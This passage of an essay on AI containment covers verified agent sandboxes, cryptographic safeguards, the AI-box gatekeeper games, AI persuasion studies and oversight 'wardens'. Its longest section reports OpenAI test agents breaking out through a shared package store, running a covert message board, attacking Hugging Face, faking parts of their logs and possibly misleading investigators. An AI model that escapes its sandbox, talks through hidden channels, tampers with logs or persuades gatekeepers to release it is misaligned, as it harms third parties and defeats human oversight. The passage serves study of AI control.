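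Writing such proofs by hand takes a lot of expert labour, so AI models did most of it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explored the code, and Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the formal rules and proofs. The four runs covered two example agents, one that reads files and one that looks things up in documents. Each run used between 1.6 and 3.4 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Dafny accepted every proof, taking 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through an agent's steps.

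An AI can reasonably write the safety proof for an AI's box, because Dafny rejects any faulty step, whoever wrote it. But Dafny can't check whether the rule being proved is the one people wanted. Moon and Varshney therefore withheld the framework's code from the model while it wrote the rules, so that it could not just describe what the code already did. They also damaged each proof in two ways and required Dafny to reject the damaged versions.

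These precautions did not catch everything. When Moon and Varshney let the model see the document agent's code, it found that their template had a place to record tool calls but none to record which documents the agent read. It left the record of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded call must be on the approved list then held only because no calls were recorded. The proof passed every check, even though nothing monitored which documents the agent read. Moon and Varshney recommend also testing that each rule applies to something.

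The example is small, and they say the real engineering test will be frameworks with dozens of kinds of action. Even so, quick checking is important for outsiders, because an overseer with the files could repeat the check in seconds instead of taking the operator's word for the result. This is rarely possible with safety tests.

### The parts of the guarantee that depend on people

The guarantee holds only if several things are true that Dafny cannot establish:

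| What has to be true | How it could fail | Who has to secure it |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is the right one | It covers reading files, but the danger is in writing them | The people who write and review the rule |
| The verified software is what runs, and every effect passes through it | Someone installs a different version or adds a second connection | The operator's engineers, and whoever approves their changes |
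| The operating system and hardware are sound | A flaw lets the agent bypass the layer | Suppliers, and the staff who install their repairs |
| No permitted action does harm | The agent puts dangerous advice in a permitted file | The people who choose the actions and those who use the results |

If each of these had a 95% chance of being true, independently of the others, the chance that all four were true would be about 81%, and a better proof could not raise it.

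Choosing a rule takes judgment as well as logic. PocketFlow's file rule requires a file's location to begin with the name of the working folder. But one file can have several names, so somebody has to check that a rule about names has the intended effect on files. Moon and Varshney also warn that a broad action can make the guarantee nearly meaningless. If the list includes "run any command", the layer can prove that the agent ran a command but little about what the command did.

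If the operator configures a test environment wrongly, the proof does not apply to the system that is actually running. Hardware can help outsiders check for this. In *Airlock*, Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues (2026) run an agent and its supervising software in separate hardware-protected compartments, which let an outside verifier check what software the operator loaded. They caution that this cannot prove that the agent is honest or that the software has not been compromised since it was loaded.

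Suppliers are mainly responsible for the operating system, and they also make mistakes. Moon and Varshney cite Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system that went unnoticed for nearly a decade until researchers disclosed it in April 2026. They recommend putting an ordinary sandbox underneath the verified layer to limit the damage from such flaws. When a flaw is disclosed, an operator depends on somebody to hear of it and install the repair promptly.

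The hardest question in the table is whether a permitted action does harm, and it raises again the problem that Alfonseca and colleagues identified. The layer can check where a file goes, but it does not assess whether the contents are true or manipulative. Moon and Varshney leave that assessment to other methods.

### Limits that apply to any intelligence

Proofs about software depend on the systems it runs on. Some researchers look for safeguards in mathematics and physics, where even a superintelligence would face limits. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a 2025 report by Vermeer and Heitzenrater for the American research organisation RAND, proposes using three kinds of limit: the difficulty of some computations, the limits on what anyone can learn from a signal, and the constraints on moving things in the physical world. They hypothesise that engineers can combine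 these limits into useful defences, although perfect containment may never exist.

In their example, Alice and Bob want to exchange a message that an AI called AIvan is trying to read. At first AIvan can find encryption keys stored on a computer, so Alice and Bob move the keys offline. As AIvan's abilities grow, they shield their equipment against stray signals and adopt encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Finally, they assume that AIvan may discover new physics, so they use a one-time pad.

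A one-time pad is a list of random letters that only the sender and receiver have. The sender uses each letter of the pad to determine how far to shift the matching letter of the message along the alphabet, and the receiver shifts it back. A three-letter message has 26³ = 17,576 possibilities. For each of these, exactly one pad would produce the letters that AIvan intercepts, and all the pads are equally likely. AIvan therefore learns only the length of the message, and greater intelligence would not reveal any more.

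A one-time pad is unbreakable only if its letters are truly random and its users keep it secret and never use it twice. In 1942 the Soviet office that printed these pads chose to duplicate thousands of pages, and American codebreakers later used the repetition to read some of the messages.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater recognise that an AI may target the people rather than the cipher. They reply that persuasion is uncertain and each attempt risks detection, especially if the safeguards require several people to agree. They measure a defence's success by how much time and effort it forces the attacker to spend and how likely it makes detection, so somebody must be watching and able to respond. They acknowledge that researchers still have to formalise and test the hypothesis.

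These safeguards also differ from a box in that they surround the things an AI might attack, so they would help against a system that a careless developer had never boxed or that a criminal was using deliberately. A published reply to the report welcomed this advantage but objected that such hardening works only if people adopt it widely, which would require support from political leaders and probably the public. It also pointed out that human attackers have already defeated air gaps and other safeguards of the kind RAND recommends, and that a superintelligence may arrive before repeated security reviews can be completed.

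The point about adoption is especially strong. A 0.1% chance of a serious breach in a year is good for a single organisation, but if 1,000 organisations each independently have that chance, the probability that at least one has a breach is 63%. Alice and Bob can protect their message by agreeing between themselves, whereas protecting a country's power stations, waterworks and laboratories would require every owner to pay for the precautions, including those who do not believe that a superintelligence will ever exist.

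## The gatekeeper games: one person as the whole institution

The smallest institution that can run a box is one person who decides whether the system stays inside. In 2002 Yudkowsky devised a game to test how reliable such a person would be. Two people talk privately by text. One plays an AI in a box, and the other plays a gatekeeper who has resolved to keep it there. The AI player wins if the gatekeeper agrees to let it out.

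Yudkowsky explained the game's purpose in a July 2002 email, *Re: AI-Box Experiments*. People kept telling him they would build an AI and keep it contained until it convinced them it was friendly. When he replied that it could manipulate them, they said they couldn't imagine anything it might say that would change their minds. He wanted the game to show that they were wrong.

### The rules

Yudkowsky published rules for the game after playing twice. The gatekeeper has to keep talking for at least two hours but may refuse to release the AI for any reason or none, and may drop out of character. The AI player may not offer anything real, such as money after the game. Only a deliberate release counts, so the AI player can't win by tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words, or by getting them to accept plans for a machine that a real AI could use to escape.

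Other rules remove nearly everything an organisation could add to one person's judgement. The gatekeeper alone can release the AI, and is allowed to do so. The AI player never has to face a committee, and the gatekeeper may not consult real friends. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. If the gatekeeper tests a cure the AI has supplied, the AI player decides what the test found.

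Yudkowsky chose these conditions to isolate the claim that a mind far more capable than ours could take over a person's mind through text alone. They suit that purpose, but they mean that the results apply to lone gatekeepers, and an operator doesn't have to rely on a single person.

### Who let the AI out

Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games and offered each gatekeeper a small sum for keeping it in the box. Nathan Russell, offered $10 in March 2002, and David McFadzean, offered $20 that July, both let it out.

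In a later essay, *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games, which he played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped playing because he disliked the person he became when he started to lose.

Higher stakes may have made the gatekeepers harder to persuade, but five games are too few to tell. If the stakes made no difference and the three wins fell at random among the five games, there would be a 30% chance that both low-stakes games were wins. The later players also differed from the earlier ones. Yudkowsky thought the later players were curious, whereas he had picked the earlier ones because they sincerely believed that no AI could persuade them.

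Other people took up the game. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, by Bloom and Multicore, mentions 26 games by Justin Corwin, who approached his own subjects and set no time limit. He persuaded many but not all of them. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a player who writes as Tuxedage reported one win as the gatekeeper and one as the AI. Wondering whether the win as the AI was luck, Tuxedage played the AI again, against the two highest bidders, and lost to both. One of them had agreed to pay $300 for the game and $750 if the AI got out, and held firm for two and a half hours.

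### What a secret game can show

The people Yudkowsky was arguing with had claimed that nothing anyone said could change their minds. One honest counterexample is enough to refute that, and the games seem to have produced several. Some people let the system out after resolving not to, even though only a human was playing the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* describes a later example.

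The games cannot show how often this would happen. Nobody assigned players at random or ran a comparison group, and the gatekeepers either volunteered or were picked by the AI player. Even if Yudkowsky's five games were a fair sample, three wins would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 15% to 95%. He calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

There is also very little to inspect, because the rules forbid both players to reveal anything except the outcome unless both agree. Two days after his first email, Yudkowsky explained that he didn't want people to read a transcript and conclude that they would have resisted. This is a fair worry, since hindsight makes most arguments look weak. But secrecy also prevents anyone from checking whether the gatekeeper changed their mind about the box or, for example, reported a release so that others would take the danger seriously. A reader,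 Hal Finney, suggested that outsiders question the gatekeeper in public beforehand, which would at least have recorded how determined the gatekeeper was. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* page lists one game by other players that has a published log.

Because a person plays the AI, the games could understate or overstate the risk of a real AI talking its way out. A superintelligence would presumably argue better than Yudkowsky, so his losses are weak evidence of what it could do. But giving in may also be easier in a game, where the gatekeeper releases nobody and loses only a small bet. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* compares the gatekeeper with a prison guard and argues that Yudkowsky probably couldn't talk his way out of a real prison in a few hours, since guards seldom let prisoners go, even ones cleverer than they are.

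The comparison is a good one, but the prison itself may explain most of what the essay attributes to the guard's firmness. A guard has no right to free anybody, and would have to get a prisoner past locked doors and colleagues and then explain the escape. Yudkowsky's rules give the gatekeeper both the right and the means to let the AI out.

### AI systems against expert persuaders

Researchers have since measured how well actual AI systems persuade people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison with experts. The team, which included staff of the UK AI Security Institute, ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

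In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then discussed it by text, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. They were randomly assigned an AI or a human persuader and weren't told which. A control group talked to an AI about a neutral subject instead. The figures below are average shifts towards the proposal, in points on the scale, compared with the control group.

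| Human persuaders | Number | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the proposals, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place, but they still trailed the AI by 4.1 points. No human persuader in the first two experiments had an individual estimate higher than the AI's average.

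When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to replies of about 50 words, sent after about a minute and a half, it no longer did better than the coached debaters. This is some support for narrowing a box's output, although an AI that equals the best human persuaders is still a formidable opponent for a gatekeeper.

The fourth experiment used real money. Each person received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking with an AI or a canvasser from a firm that had raised funds for the charity for years. The canvassers raised average donations by 6.6p compared with the control group, and the AI raised them by 21.3p.

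### From strangers to a trained guard

These data are far better than those from the games, but they concern an easier task. The participants had signed up for paid surveys and had nothing to lose by changing their minds about a policy. A guard knows that the system is an AI, has instructions to keep it in, and may lose a job for disobeying. Giving away part of an unexpected pound is much easier than disobeying under those conditions. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the donation as low-stakes and note that people who would never opt into such a conversation may respond differently.

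An average shift is also a poor measure of how the people who are hardest to persuade respond. A gain of 13 points could come from many undecided people moving a long way while those with firm views didn't move. A more relevant result is that 48% of the people who initially opposed the proposal supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. But those opponents had no training, and many may not have cared much about the issue.

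Training might help gatekeepers resist manipulation. Participants in *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) played the role of a language model in an exercise about how such models learn. Afterwards they were more resistant to manipulative persuasion and viewed ethical recommendations from an AI more favourably. A gatekeeper needs both, because the box is useless if the gatekeeper refuses everything.

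The effect of time is harder to judge, because a game lasts two hours but a guard may work for years. If a guard had a one in 1,000 chance of giving in on each shift, and the shifts were independent, the chance of giving in at least once would be 22% over a year of 250 shifts. Assuming independence may be too pessimistic. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) found that AI systems beat paid human persuaders at steering people's answers to quiz questions, but that people complied less over repeated rounds as they learned the AI was unreliable. A guard would not learn such distrust from a system that gave good advice until it tried to exploit the guard's trust.

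There is very little direct evidence about staff. In *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control*, Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) asked eight researchers how well an AI could persuade people in AI laboratories, got widely differing estimates, and proposed human trials as the next step.

### What a second observer adds

A box does not have to depend on one person. In 2002 Yudkowsky listed variants of his game with a committee of gatekeepers, but he had no time to try them. A later experiment tested a simpler setup, in which an adviser watches the conversation but has no power.

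Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Wardens*, had 120 people make decisions with an AI's help, such as whom to hire or how much access to their computer to give a coding assistant. In half of the tasks, the AI had a hidden goal that went against the user's interests. Some participants also had a "warden", a second AI that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but could not block anything.

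With the warden in place, the rate at which people made the choice the hidden goal required fell from 65.4% to 30.4%. Some people counted in the first figure would probably have chosen badly without any encouragement, so the difference between the two figures is more informative. The warden was a weaker model than the one it watched, which is encouraging for efforts to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

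The warden reduced the AI's success rate by 39 percentage points on the request for computer access, the task most like a gatekeeper's decision. On the hiring task, the drop was 19 points, which could have been due to chance.

The warden also made people more suspicious of honest assistants, whose success fell by 8.6 points. An operator might gladly accept that loss for safety, but staff who want their work done will notice it every day. Participants also saw the warning while they were making their choice. At a real operator, the person who sees a warning may not be the one who decides, and staff can see a warning and not act on it, as happened at OpenAI in 2026.

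### Three gatekeepers and one deadline

Giving the extra people a veto should add more protection than giving them a voice. Suppose that each of three gatekeepers wrongly agrees to 10% of requests to open the box. If all three have to agree and their mistakes are independent, the box opens wrongly on 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of requests, a hundredth of the rate with one gatekeeper.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the three report to the same manager, who wants the work finished by Friday, they may all give way on the same day. If their only information is one engineer's summary, a mistake in it misleads all of them. In the extreme case, every failure has a shared cause, and all three fail together 10% of the time, as often as one gatekeeper alone.

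Most real arrangements lie in between. The middle column below assumes that a shared cause makes all three people fail on 5% of occasions. On the other occasions they fail independently, at a rate that brings each person's total failure rate to 10%.

| Rule for opening the box | Failures independent | Half of each person's failures shared | All failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one gatekeeper may open it | 27.1% | 19.2% | 10% |
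| Two of the three must agree | 2.8% | 5.8% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 5.0% | 10% |

As the top row shows, three people who can each open the box alone are more dangerous than one. When half of the failures are shared, adding a fourth gatekeeper with a veto hardly changes the 5.0% chance that they all fail together, because the shared cause accounts for nearly all of it. If only a tenth of each person's failures were shared, the three would still fail together 1.1% of the time, ten times the rate obtained by multiplying their individual failure rates. An operator in this position would do better to give one gatekeeper a different manager than to hire another.

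Gatekeepers of the same boxed AI share it as a source of information, so an argument that persuades one has a good chance of persuading the next, particularly if they have similar training and read the same transcript. RAND proposes requiring several people's agreement as a defence against persuasion. The strength of that defence therefore depends on how different those people are and what each has read.

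Vetoes also block good requests. If each of the three gatekeepers independently refuses 10% of the requests that deserve approval, only 72.9% of those requests get through. Staff who have more than a quarter of their reasonable requests refused will press for fewer or more lenient gatekeepers.

### A system that nobody may release

The people Yudkowsky argued with planned to release their AI once it had convinced them. A stricter operator could decide that a particular system will never leave the box, whatever it says, and delete it when the work is finished. A guard who follows this rule doesn't need to judge the AI's arguments for release, because even a brilliant one will be refused.

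The games suggest that a rule against opening the box is weak when it is only the guard's private resolution. Any gatekeeper could have won by typing "no" for two hours, but some still changed their minds. An organisation can do better by giving the guard no authority to open the box, so that a colleague who sees it open knows at once that something is wrong. It also has to remove the means of release, because someone without authority might still be able to let the AI out. Yudkowsky's rules set aside one such case, a night janitor with a mobile phone.

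Homer's *Odyssey* contains an old design for this. Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he plugs his crew's ears with wax, has them tie him to the mast, and orders them to tie him tighter if he begs to be let go. Only Odysseus can hear the song, and he cannot steer the ship. An operator could likewise have only staff who cannot open the box talk to the system, and keep what it writes from those who can. The staff who can open the box would then have to rely on the others for their information, which brings back some of the shared failures in the table.

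The harder problem is that whoever wrote the rule can usually change it. A rival's new product may be enough to persuade managers to release the AI, even if the AI never argues for it. If the chief executive can change the rule alone, the box depends on one person's judgement, as it did in the game.

Operators can make a rule harder to change by publishing it, so that outsiders notice an amendment, by requiring the consent of a body that gains nothing from the release, or by imposing a waiting period. Some evidence supports a waiting period. When Hackenburg and colleagues questioned participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect on their opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. After about four and a half months, the researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations. A pause of several months might therefore let much of a system's influence wear off, if the managers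 stopped talking to it. A company racing its competitors would find such a pause very expensive and would be tempted to shorten it.

Even a rule against release that nobody can change doesn't cover the system's answers. People outside may still act on what it tells them, and an operator who blocks the answers too faces the "safe, but useless" objection. The rule is easiest to keep when the operator only wants to test the system, because nobody is waiting for it to come out.

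## OpenAI and Hugging Face, 2026: warnings seen and not acted on

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble in May, in June and six days before the attack. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed some of them and failed to act on others. The main source for what the staff knew and decided is the technical report that OpenAI released on 26 August, in which the company concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

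### The test and its one opening

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises that test whether a model can turn a software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it ran them without the filters that stop its public products from helping with hacking. Most of the agents used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. OpenAI did not intend to release this model.

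Each agent had its own sandbox and was supposed to have no contact with the others. But the agents needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them all access to a shared internal store of software packages, and many agents used the same login.

Some of the exercises probably have no solution. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the exercises (22%), and these made up 93% of those that agents later discussed with one another. An agent that rarely gives up on an impossible task is likely to try things that the task does not allow.

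### April to June: the first signs

On 20 April an agent wrote a file to the package store, which was meant only for fetching software. On 12 May another agent left a note there asking for a file that was missing from its task. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the store became a message board. In Lampson's terms, it was a storage channel. It broke a requirement that Babcock and colleagues had set out ten years earlier, that simultaneous experiments must not be able to communicate. By 26 May, agents had also used the store to reach the internet.

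Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI's report records no response. The cryptographer Matthew Green writes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (2026) that the team "did nothing about it". That may be unfair, since the team could have told somebody who then did nothing, but either way the agents went on using the store.

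The delay mattered because OpenAI was also training models in this environment. A model in training gets a reward when it completes a task, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever it did to earn the reward. OpenAI later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for probing the systems around them and for communicating through improvised channels. The research model was in training while the message board and the route to the internet were open. OpenAI thinks that rewards for using such channels probably made agents more likely to use the store as a message board during the July tests. If OpenAI had responded promptly in May, it might have changed the model's behavior as well as its containment.

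The second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool detected agents scanning the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym. They also found that the agents were using the package store as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. This diagnosis was largely correct, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They had not discovered that agents had taken administrator control of the store the day before.

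### The repair of 5 and 6 July

The store stopped working late on 4 July because the agents were using it so heavily. While restoring it the next day, responders found the unauthorised administrator account. They took the store offline, revoked the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt version running early on 6 July. They also removed the shared login, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI allowed the tests to restart on 7 July.

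Responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but OpenAI's report says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about it at the time of the repair. Without that knowledge, they could easily have mistaken the problem for a flaw in one server, which a rebuild would fix. But the agents were helping each other look for flaws and could be expected to find another.

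Agents reached the internet through the rebuilt store again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July, when it had been online for 47 hours. The next alert in OpenAI's record came eleven days later.

Green calls the repair a "band-aid". On 19 July, agents took over the machine running the store by using a Linux flaw that had been public for weeks, and Green criticises OpenAI for not having fixed it. Moon and Varshney's proofs assume that somebody promptly installs fixes for such flaws, which OpenAI had not done.

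### 8 to 13 July: the attack

The most detailed account of these days is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, worked on it with Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them found a new message board in the rebuilt store and posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

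The agents exploited software flaws and used leaked credentials to reach systems outside their box. Early on 11 July they extracted confidential information, including credentials, from Hugging Face's systems. By 13 July they had run code on 41 parts of the company's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

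OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online, but METR says they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn about an automated grader, which they believed would read the record of their work and reject any answer they had reached by cheating. According to METR, within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. As far as METR understands, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

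The difference matters for prevention. If the agents attacked only to get the answers, hiding the answers better would remove the reason for the attack. But if METR is right, they already had the answers and attacked because of what they falsely believed about how OpenAI would check their work.

### Why the victim published first

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. It had reported the attack to the FBI without knowing who or what was responsible, according to *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but as a customer asking whether its own data was affected.

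On 19 July OpenAI's security tool raised another alert, this time because agents were attacking OpenAI's own systems. Responders investigating the alert found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. On 20 July they contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled and learned that it had already cancelled two of them in response to the attack. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) calls this his favourite detail of the affair in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the address of OpenAI's package store. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its role on 21 July.

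OpenAI was slow to find out partly because it monitored for damage to itself. An attack on another company's servers may not trigger an alert at the company where it starts. If the agents had left OpenAI's own systems alone on 19 July, OpenAI might not have discovered the attack until Hugging Face traced it back.

| Date | What OpenAI's staff saw | What they did | Timing relative to 11 July |
|---|---|---|---|
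| About 26 May | A message board and forbidden internet access | No action on record | 46 days before |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the network and using the message board | Advised that the run could continue | 14 days before |
| 5 July | An unauthorised administrator in the package store | Rebuilt the store and restarted tests two days later | 6 days before |
| 19 July | Agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | Began stopping the tests the same day | 8 days after |

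### Who owned the alert, and who could stop the run

The package store had flaws that even its maker did not know about, it connected agents that were supposed to be separate, and the machine beneath it ran an outdated version of Linux. These were failures of the barrier. The shared login also weakened the barrier, but it is harder to classify because OpenAI had chosen it. OpenAI's report says that the controls balanced security against usefulness, based on the company's understanding of the threat at the time.

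The alert of 27 June went to on-call security responders. They may have been reassured because it came from a hacking test, in which agents are supposed to behave like hackers. OpenAI now says that this kind of behaviour doesn't always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident, and that recognising it can take specialists from several teams. In June the decision rested on the advice of the on-call responders.

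OpenAI plans to "clarify decision rights" for such incidents, including who may pause the work, who arranges to notify affected companies and who approves a restart. This suggests the answers were not clear in June. OpenAI has also expanded a system in which an AI monitor reads the reasoning that agents write down as they work. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the work unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. It is also building a way to end a test automatically when nobody responds.

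The new rule stops a run unless somebody can show that it is safe to continue, whereas on 27 June the run continued because nobody had made a good enough case for stopping it. The new rule would have mattered even on 19 July, when staff responded fairly quickly. The alert came at 12:03, and they began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as keys and credentials, and took over the machine that the package store ran on. A stop within an hour of the alert would have come before both.

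If the monitor raises many false alarms, the rule may interrupt many runs that have already used a lot of computing time. Researchers who lose work this way will want OpenAI to raise the threshold for an alert, much as Bostrom expected developers to lose patience with tripwires.

Stopping everything also requires a complete list of what is running. On 23 July OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked away its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Six days later they found and shut down another version.

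### What the outside investigators could see

Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI. They had access to the messages from the main board and about 1,300 records of individual agents' work, including the agents' reasoning. The access was unusually good, and METR says it sets an excellent precedent.

But OpenAI had limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. Fortune (2026) gives the starting date as 7 July, which is closer to the period the investigators covered in practice, since they saw only one agent's record from before the rebuild. They did not examine the events of May, the later attack on OpenAI's systems, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. They also did not see OpenAI's report before it came out or try to confirm its claims.

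The table's entries therefore rest almost entirely on OpenAI's word. They are probably accurate, because a company has little reason to invent evidence of its own negligence. But OpenAI could have a reason to leave some decisions out, and the investigators could not have known if it had.

OpenAI also had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. They acknowledge that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their findings.

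The investigators also had far too much material for three people to read, a problem any overseer of such a system would share. Reading 70,000 messages and files at ten seconds each would take one person 24 eight-hour days, and many entries were hard to understand without context. The investigators had to rely on AI agents for most of the analysis. These agents used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators found mistakes in its work and could not rule out that it had deliberately misled them.

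The records were not completely reliable. METR estimates that an agent had faked part of the record of its actions in about 7% of them, although every case the investigators found was a small and obvious test. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements may refer to different logs, but Babcock and colleagues had good reason to require that a box prevent the system from altering its own logs.

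James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, considered OpenAI's explanation plausible but said that the public lacked the details to verify it. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), he says that a company has an understandable reason not to publish a detailed description of its sandbox, but that security usually improves when more people look for problems. Giving access to a few trusted outsiders is a reasonable compromise if they can examine the parts that matter. The Decoder reports that METR has called for independent investigations that would look for causes in a model's training and assess whether the developer's remedies would work. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

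### Pauses in August and September

On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. The later pauses affected its commercial plans more directly. According to Axios, the company said on 18 August that it had put a two-week pause on the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. In its September statement *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said that it had held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

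On 20 September an agent in a training run got past the network restrictions again and contacted a chatbot outside the box, and OpenAI stopped that run. The Press Trust of India reported that by 25 September OpenAI had announced a wider pause, covering training, evaluation and other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Associated Press linked this pause to a different disclosure, that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites during the summer. A few days later Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests.

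OpenAI responded very differently to two similar events. In May its staff saw agents on the internet without permission, and the work continued for weeks. In September OpenAI ended a run because one agent had made contact with a chatbot, and a much wider pause followed within five days. The barrier had failed again despite two months of rebuilding, so what had improved was mostly OpenAI's response.

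The reason the response improved is less clear. The new procedures may have worked as intended, but by September OpenAI was also under intense public scrutiny, which may not last. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards in place. That leaves the decision to the company that loses by waiting, which is the conflict of interest described in the fourth premise of the argument about keepers.

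### Would a better barrier have been enough?

Some commentators see the incident mainly as an engineering failure. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, a software vendor, argues that the incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He recommends a published scale that scores each layer of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A layer gets 2 if the agent can't bypass it but the operator could reconfigure it, and 3 if nobody can undo it once it is in place. Layers therefore score higher when they depend less on the operator's later decisions.

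He is right that a faultless barrier would have kept the agents from reaching Hugging Face even if staff had ignored every alert. It is less clear that OpenAI could have built such a barrier while keeping the package store, because the store contained flaws nobody had yet discovered.

OpenAI could have closed the opening sooner, however. On 20 July it cut off all outgoing network access from the research environment, at least at first, and blocked the agents from the store, which it later removed. Neither step required new technology, and OpenAI could have taken both on 5 July or in May. They would have made the tests less convenient and might have made some impossible, and nobody had yet decided that the better barrier was worth the inconvenience.

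IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) emphasizes the response instead. The timeline of 11 July gives this reading some support. At 04:38 the agents first got Hugging Face's systems to disclose confidential information, and at 16:07 they first ran commands there. If OpenAI had received an alert at 04:38 and reacted as quickly as it did on 19 July, it would have begun stopping the tests at about 10:12, nearly six hours before the agents could run commands there. Some credentials would still have leaked, but Hugging Face would probably have suffered much less.

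OpenAI makes the stronger claim that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, but OpenAI designed the expanded monitoring after learning what the agents had done, and METR's investigation did not cover the claim.

Speed alone would not have been enough either. OpenAI acted quickly on 5 July and took the store offline that day, but agents were back on the internet less than three days later. If the staff had stopped the run on 27 June, they might well have made a similar repair and restarted with the same result. To do better, the people in charge of the repair needed to know what the responders had learned about the message board in June.

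Three inadequate responses in a row also suggest a common cause, such as unclear authority to stop a run. If staff handled 70% of serious warnings well, and each response were independent, they would mishandle three in a row only 2.7% of the time. But the incident became known because every response failed, so this calculation exaggerates the case against OpenAI. Warnings that staff handle well seldom lead to a public report, so outsiders can't count them.

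### Accidents that nobody could have foreseen

*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* offers a more forgiving interpretation. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the term "normal accident" for an accident that arises from unexpected interactions between the parts of a complicated system, and that no single precaution would reliably prevent. The essay compares the attack to the Morris worm of 1988, a student's experiment that spread out of control and disabled about 6,000 computers, roughly a tenth of the internet. It argues that people should expect such incidents and even welcome them as preparation for deliberate attacks.

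Perrow's idea fits the barrier's failure well. The attack required an impossible exercise, a persistent model, a shared store and several unknown flaws, and few people would have predicted the combination. The idea fits the staff's decisions less well, because operators in a normal accident typically can't make sense of what is happening until it is too late, whereas OpenAI's responders had understood much of it two weeks before the attack. The essay quotes Dean Ball, an OpenAI vice-president, who was troubled that agents had operated "undetected for weeks". By OpenAI's own account, its staff had detected them at least twice before the store broke down.

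### Isolation and detection

In a passage that Willison (2026) quotes, Green also points out that agents in separate sandboxes influenced one another by leaving instructions in a shared place. He thinks the same could happen with personal assistants that share email or documents. A message that hijacks one assistant and gets it to pass the message on would be a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine by itself.

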